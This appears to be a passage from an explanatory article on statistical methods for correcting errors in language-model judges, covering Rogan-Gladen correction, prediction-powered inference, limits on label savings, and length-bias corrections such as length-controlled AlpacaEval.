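Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee and colleagues apply it to language-model judges. In the earlier example, the evaluator accepted 30% of system A's wrong answers, rejected 10% of its correct ones and gave it a score of 78%. The correction changes that score to 0.48 ÷ 0.6, or 80%. The evaluator accepted 60% of system B's wrong answers, so the correction changes B's score from 81% to 0.21 ÷ 0.3, or 70%. Both corrected scores match the systems' true accuracies.

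### Why each system needs its own error rates

Measuring the evaluator's error rates on one system and reusing them for others saves on expensive labels, but it can make a comparison less accurate. Correcting B's score with A's error rates raises it from 81% to 85%. B then appears to lead A by 5 points. Its lead in the raw scores was 3 points, and it is actually 10 points behind.

Reusing the same rates, a and r, to correct both scores cannot fix a wrong ranking if the evaluator does better than guessing. The correction subtracts a from each score and then divides by 1 − a − r, so the gap between the scores is divided by that same number. For an imperfect evaluator, the number is between 0 and 1, so the correction widens the gap but doesn't change the order.

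Fiedler found this on the biology questions, where Gemma 3 was really 4.8 points ahead of Qwen 2.5 but trailed by 12.7 when Mistral Large judged. Correcting both systems with shared error rates put Gemma 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19.4 to 49.3. Correcting each system with its own error rates put Gemma 0.2 points behind, but the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead. The interval was this wide because Mistral Large barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The factor 1 − a − r was 0.38 for Qwen but only 0.09 for Gemma, and dividing by a number so close to zero magnifies sampling error.

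Fiedler recommends reporting this factor for each system, along with the difference between the two factors and its confidence interval. A clear difference rules out using the same error rates for both systems, but sharing them can mislead even when no clear difference is found. On maths questions, the interval for the difference included zero and the two systems were practically tied, yet using shared error rates put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded a tie.

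### How uncertain error rates widen the interval

A corrected score is uncertain because the evaluator scored a limited number of outputs and because a and r are themselves estimates. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance:

variance of p = [q(1 − q) ÷ n + (1 − p)² × a(1 − a) ÷ m₀ + p² × r(1 − r) ÷ m₁] ÷ (1 − a − r)²

Here n is the number of outputs that only the evaluator scored, m₀ is the number that people labelled as wrong, and m₁ is the number they labelled as correct. Running the evaluator on more outputs shrinks only the first term, and shrinking the other two requires more human labels.

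In an example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 labels give an interval 10 points wide for an evaluator with error rates of 30% and 10%. But the evaluator's score in that example is 30%, which implies a true accuracy of about zero. The formula above gives about 560 labels for A and about 2,200 for B, split equally between correct and wrong outputs. If the tester ignored the evaluator and had people label random outputs, about 250 labels for A and 320 for B would give the same precision.

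So this correction can require more human labels than it saves. Lee and colleagues compared it with using human labels alone on contests from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two chatbot answers. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough for the correction to do better, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On the easier AlpacaEval benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. If a judge is equally accurate on correct and wrong outputs, their formula requires that accuracy to be at least 85% when the evaluated system is right half the time, and at least 89% when it is right 80% of the time.

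The correction can give impossible results when there are very few labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether language models' recommendations were in a catalogue. Only three of the labelled films were outside the catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates for films were negative. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that found no defects in a batch of conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23. The correction can't raise a reported defect rate of zero, so only human review could have revealed the problem.

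Crayton applied the correction separately to the two prompts in the study of invented facts. After correction, the effect of the confident prompt could be anywhere from a fall of 14.6 points to a rise of 19.7, so it remained unclear whether the prompt did harm.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't need a or r. The tester averages the evaluator's scores over the unlabelled outputs, then measures how far those scores are off on a labelled sample:

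estimate = average score on unlabelled outputs + average of (label − score) on labelled outputs

Suppose the evaluator passes 81% of 1,000 outputs from B. People label another 200 of B's outputs, chosen at random, and the evaluator scores those too. People mark 140 correct (70%), while the evaluator passes 162 (81%). The human labels average 11 points lower than the evaluator's scores, so the corrected estimate of B's share of correct outputs is 81 − 11 = 70%. The method also works with graded scores. It assumes that the labelled outputs are a random sample of that system's outputs, so each system again needs its own labels.

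If the evaluator is poor, the correction can add more noise than the extra scores remove. A tuned version, PPI++, therefore gives the evaluator's scores a weight, λ:

estimate = average label + λ × (average score on unlabelled outputs − average score on labelled outputs)

Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the evaluator's scores. The tester sets λ according to how closely the scores follow the labels.

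The table shows each method applied to A and B, assuming human labels for 200 randomly chosen outputs per system and evaluator scores for another 1,000 per system. A and B answer different questions, and A's true lead is 10 points.

| Method | A's lead, on average | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Raw evaluator scores | −3 points | ±3.5 points |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | 10 points | ±21 points |
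| Ordinary PPI | 10 points | ±9.2 points |
| Human labels alone | 10 points | ±8.4 points |
| PPI++ | 10 points | ±7.6 points |

The raw scores have the smallest margin of error but give the wrong answer. Rogan-Gladen does worst of the corrections because it uses the labels only to estimate a and r, and leaves out the most direct evidence, the share of labelled outputs that people marked correct. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that ordinary PPI is more precise than Rogan-Gladen in large samples, and shows that PPI++ reaches the best precision the data allow for yes-or-no verdicts.

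This evaluator makes too many mistakes to save many labels. With an evaluator that correctly judged 95% of correct outputs and 95% of wrong ones, 100 labels from A could be worth as much as 370 without it.

On Fiedler's biology questions, PPI++ recovered the right order, but with Mistral Large as the judge it put Gemma 14.9 points ahead (interval 5.9 to 23.7) when the true lead was 4.8. Three of the four PPI++ intervals across the two judges missed the true value. The method is unbiased over repeated random samples, so these errors may come from an unlucky split between labelled and unlabelled questions, which is a risk for anyone with a single calibration set.

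### Which outputs to label

Rogan-Gladen has one advantage over PPI in that the calibration set can contain a different share of correct outputs from the test set. Suppose a tester picks B's labelled outputs so that half are wrong. The evaluator passes 75% of them and people pass 50%, so PPI subtracts 25 points from B's 81% and gives 56%. Rogan-Gladen still gives 70%, because the evaluator passes the same proportion of wrong outputs regardless of how many are in the sample.

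*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) measured this trade-off with a method that learns to convert a judge's graded scores into expected labels. The method's intervals were nine times narrower than Rogan-Gladen's when the calibration set matched the test set, in which about 51% of outputs were good. Its estimate was 14 points too low when 30% of the calibration outputs were good, and 14 points too high when 70% were good. Rogan-Gladen's average error stayed below 0.7 points.

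This protection depends on the judge treating all correct outputs alike and all wrong ones alike. If the mistakes in the calibration set are mostly obvious and those in the test set are mostly subtle, *a* will be too low and both methods will fail.

A tester who uses Rogan-Gladen can also choose how many correct and how many wrong outputs to label. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten of each first, then using the error rates from this pilot to divide the remaining labels. For A, their rule gives roughly one wrong output for every two correct ones. However, a tester usually has to label several correct outputs to find a wrong one.

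*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) uses other language models to choose which items people label. It draws 20 random subsets and keeps the one on which the judge's agreement with the other models is closest to its agreement with them on the full set. The average error in estimates of the judge's agreement with people was 18.7% lower than with random selection, and the method needed 32.5% fewer labels. It can help a tester choose a judge, but it doesn't estimate any system's score. The selected subset also isn't a simple random sample, so the usual prediction-powered inference (PPI) intervals don't apply to it.

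### Why a weaker judge can't save more than half the labels

The number of human labels a judge can save depends on ρ, the correlation between its verdicts and human labels on one system's outputs. Dorner and colleagues use the Cramér-Rao bound, a standard lower limit on the variance of an unbiased estimate, to prove that no unbiased method can get more precision from n random labels than n ÷ (1 − ρ²) labels would give without the judge. They also show that PPI++ reaches this limit.

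Their main theorem applies when the judge agrees with people on at least half of the system's outputs, but no more often than the system is correct. Judges are often no more accurate than a new leading model. When the theorem applies, ρ² is at most one half, so no debiasing method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half, even if the judge scores unlimited outputs. The theorem also assumes yes-or-no labels and verdicts, a random labelled sample and an unbiased method that doesn't model the questions themselves.

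The condition means the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the system does. The judge therefore raises at least one false alarm for every real failure it catches, so its verdicts are of little use for locating the failures.

Let b be the probability that an output is correct, so its label has variance b(1 − b). Let R be the probability that the output is correct given the judge's verdict. The average variance that remains after seeing the verdict is V, the mean of R(1 − R). The verdict therefore explains a share ρ² = 1 − V ÷ (b(1 − b)) of the label's variance.

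Now suppose someone guesses each label at random, saying "correct" with probability R. The guess will be right with probability R² + (1 − R)², which averages 1 − 2V. Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge's agreement with people is no higher than b, then 1 − 2V is no higher than b either. So V is at least (1 − b) ÷ 2, and substituting this gives:

ρ² ≤ 1 − 1 ÷ (2b) ≤ ½

This also gives a tighter limit for weaker systems. If a system is right a fraction b of the time, each label is worth at most 2b labels, so the limit is 1.6 for a system that is right 80% of the time.

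The savings in practice were usually smaller still. Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible saving on MMLU (a multiple-choice exam), MT-Bench and TruthfulQA (a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions). With yes-or-no verdicts, labels were worth less than twice their number in every case except when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. This limit often held even when the judge was better than the system it judged, a case the theorem doesn't cover. In earlier studies they cite, labels were rarely worth more than 1.5 times their number.

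A judge that accepts nearly everything can agree with people often without reducing the number of human labels needed. Modest agreement, however, is enough to limit that reduction. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 agreed with voters on 68.3% of Chatbot Arena contests, excluding ties. If the contests were evenly split and its mistakes favoured neither side, the correlation ρ between its verdicts and the voters' would be about 0.37. Combining 100 human labels with its verdicts would then be as informative as having at most 116 human labels alone.

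The limit is higher when judging is much easier than answering. If the judge makes a quarter as many mistakes as the system, its scores could make each human label as useful as up to eight labels alone. An answer key can make judging that much easier, but someone has to write the key. Asking the judge for probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts also helped on MMLU. Even then, Llama 3.1 405B less than doubled the value of labels when judging the stronger Claude 3.5, though it slightly more than doubled it for a model about five points weaker than itself.

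### Setting bounds on the judge's error rates

Dorner's limits apply to unbiased methods, so a method that accepts a little bias may do better with few labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* takes this approach. It finds the values of p, a and r that make all the observed labels and verdicts most probable, but restricts a and r to limited ranges.

The labelled outputs set the limits on the error rates. If the judge accepts 6 of 20 wrong outputs, the method's default 75% interval for the false acceptance rate, a, runs from about 21% to 43%, and the search stays within that range. More labels narrow the interval. Without such limits, a small labelled set can lead the search to implausible error rates and a badly wrong estimate of p.

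The bounds lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods. A version that grouped the outputs by the judge's confidence and estimated error rates separately for each group lowered it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. This error is usually inversely proportional to the number of labels, so a 30% reduction has about the same effect as adding 43% more labels. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

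This is a useful improvement, but the bounds add no new information about the judge because they come from the same labels. A 75% interval will also miss the true error rate about a quarter of the time. The method is designed to estimate one system's failure rate. In a comparison, its bias could be larger for one system than for the other, so each would still need its own labels and bounds.

### Removing a bias without labels

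Some researchers try to avoid labels by modelling a known bias, such as a preference for long answers, and subtracting its effect. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* shows that comparisons alone can't reveal how large that effect is. The usual model gives every answer its own quality score and adds a bonus for length:

log-odds that the first answer wins = (quality₁ − quality₂) + c × (length₁ − length₂) + position effect

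Suppose that length is 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one, and that the judge prefers the long answer by log-odds of 1. The long answer could be better by 1 with no length bias (c = 0), or the two could be equally good with a length bias of c = 1. Adding any amount to the quality of every long answer and subtracting it from c leaves all the predictions unchanged, so more comparisons can't show which explanation is right. In 48 sets of real verdicts, increasing the number of comparisons 26-fold added no information about c. The tester can, however, separate position bias from quality by showing the same two answers in both orders.

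Software will still produce a "debiased" ranking, because the statistical model assumes from the start that quality is unrelated to length. On statements constructed to make that assumption true, the correction helped five cheap judges find 20 to 32 percentage points more of the best items. It made no difference to most of the leading models, which already ranked the items correctly.

The same correction made results worse where the assumption was false. On SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human ratings, people also tended to rate longer summaries higher. Across 20 articles, the method recovered 52% of the best summaries before removing the effect of length and 43% after. On Nectar, a set of chatbot answers ranked by GPT-4, the share fell from 58% to 52%.

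A few trusted labels can show whether to use the correction. The researchers applied it only if the corrected ranking matched a small set of labelled pairs at least as well as the uncorrected one. With ten or more labelled pairs, this rule never applied a harmful correction in repeated trials on 60 sets of items, although the true rate of such errors could be as high as 6%. The rule was also cautious, and with 40 labelled pairs it applied the correction in only 59% of trials where length was irrelevant to quality.

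Another solution is to write the same content at two lengths and have the judge compare the versions. Their quality is the same by design, so any preference beyond the position effect must come from length. This method needs no human labels, but it works only if the longer version adds nothing useful.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

The best-known correction for length is used in AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a system's answers to 805 instructions with a baseline model's. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) fits a regression that predicts the judge's choice from the system's identity, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. It then sets the difference in length to zero and recalculates the win rate to estimate how often the system would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

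Length control makes the benchmark much harder to game. When Dubois and colleagues told the baseline model to be concise or detailed, its raw win rate against its normal answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. With length control, it ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. Across 38 systems, length control also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, though chance could explain the improvement (p = 0.07).

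AlpacaEval partly avoids the identification problem. Its model assigns each system one quality level across hundreds of answers of different lengths, instead of a separate level for every answer, so the data can determine a length effect. But that effect is pure bias only if a system's longer answers are no better than its shorter ones after adjusting for difficulty. If the system writes longer answers when it has more useful content to include, the correction removes some real quality, as it did with the summaries.

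*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) compared both win rates with human choices for answers that GPT-4 wrote under three different prompts:

| Prompt given to GPT-4 | Human win rate | Raw AlpacaEval | Length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Improve quality | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

The raw win rate was closer to the human one than the length-controlled rate in all three cases, so it better predicted these raters' choices. Length control also reversed the order of the last two cases. However, one model under three prompts is a narrow test, and the human raters may have had a length bias too. Dubois and colleagues note that people showed similar biases in the data behind the original AlpacaEval.

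The correction is also unreliable for a system whose answers are always longer than the baseline's. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the regression must then extrapolate, because it has no answers of equal length to fit. One model in that study wrote answers averaging 1,883 characters longer than those of the model it was trained from.

Length control therefore works well against systems that pad their answers to win, but it doesn't replace asking people what they prefer. When the raw and length-controlled scores rank two systems differently, the tester can have people label a random sample of each system's contests and use PPI++ to estimate each system's human win rate.
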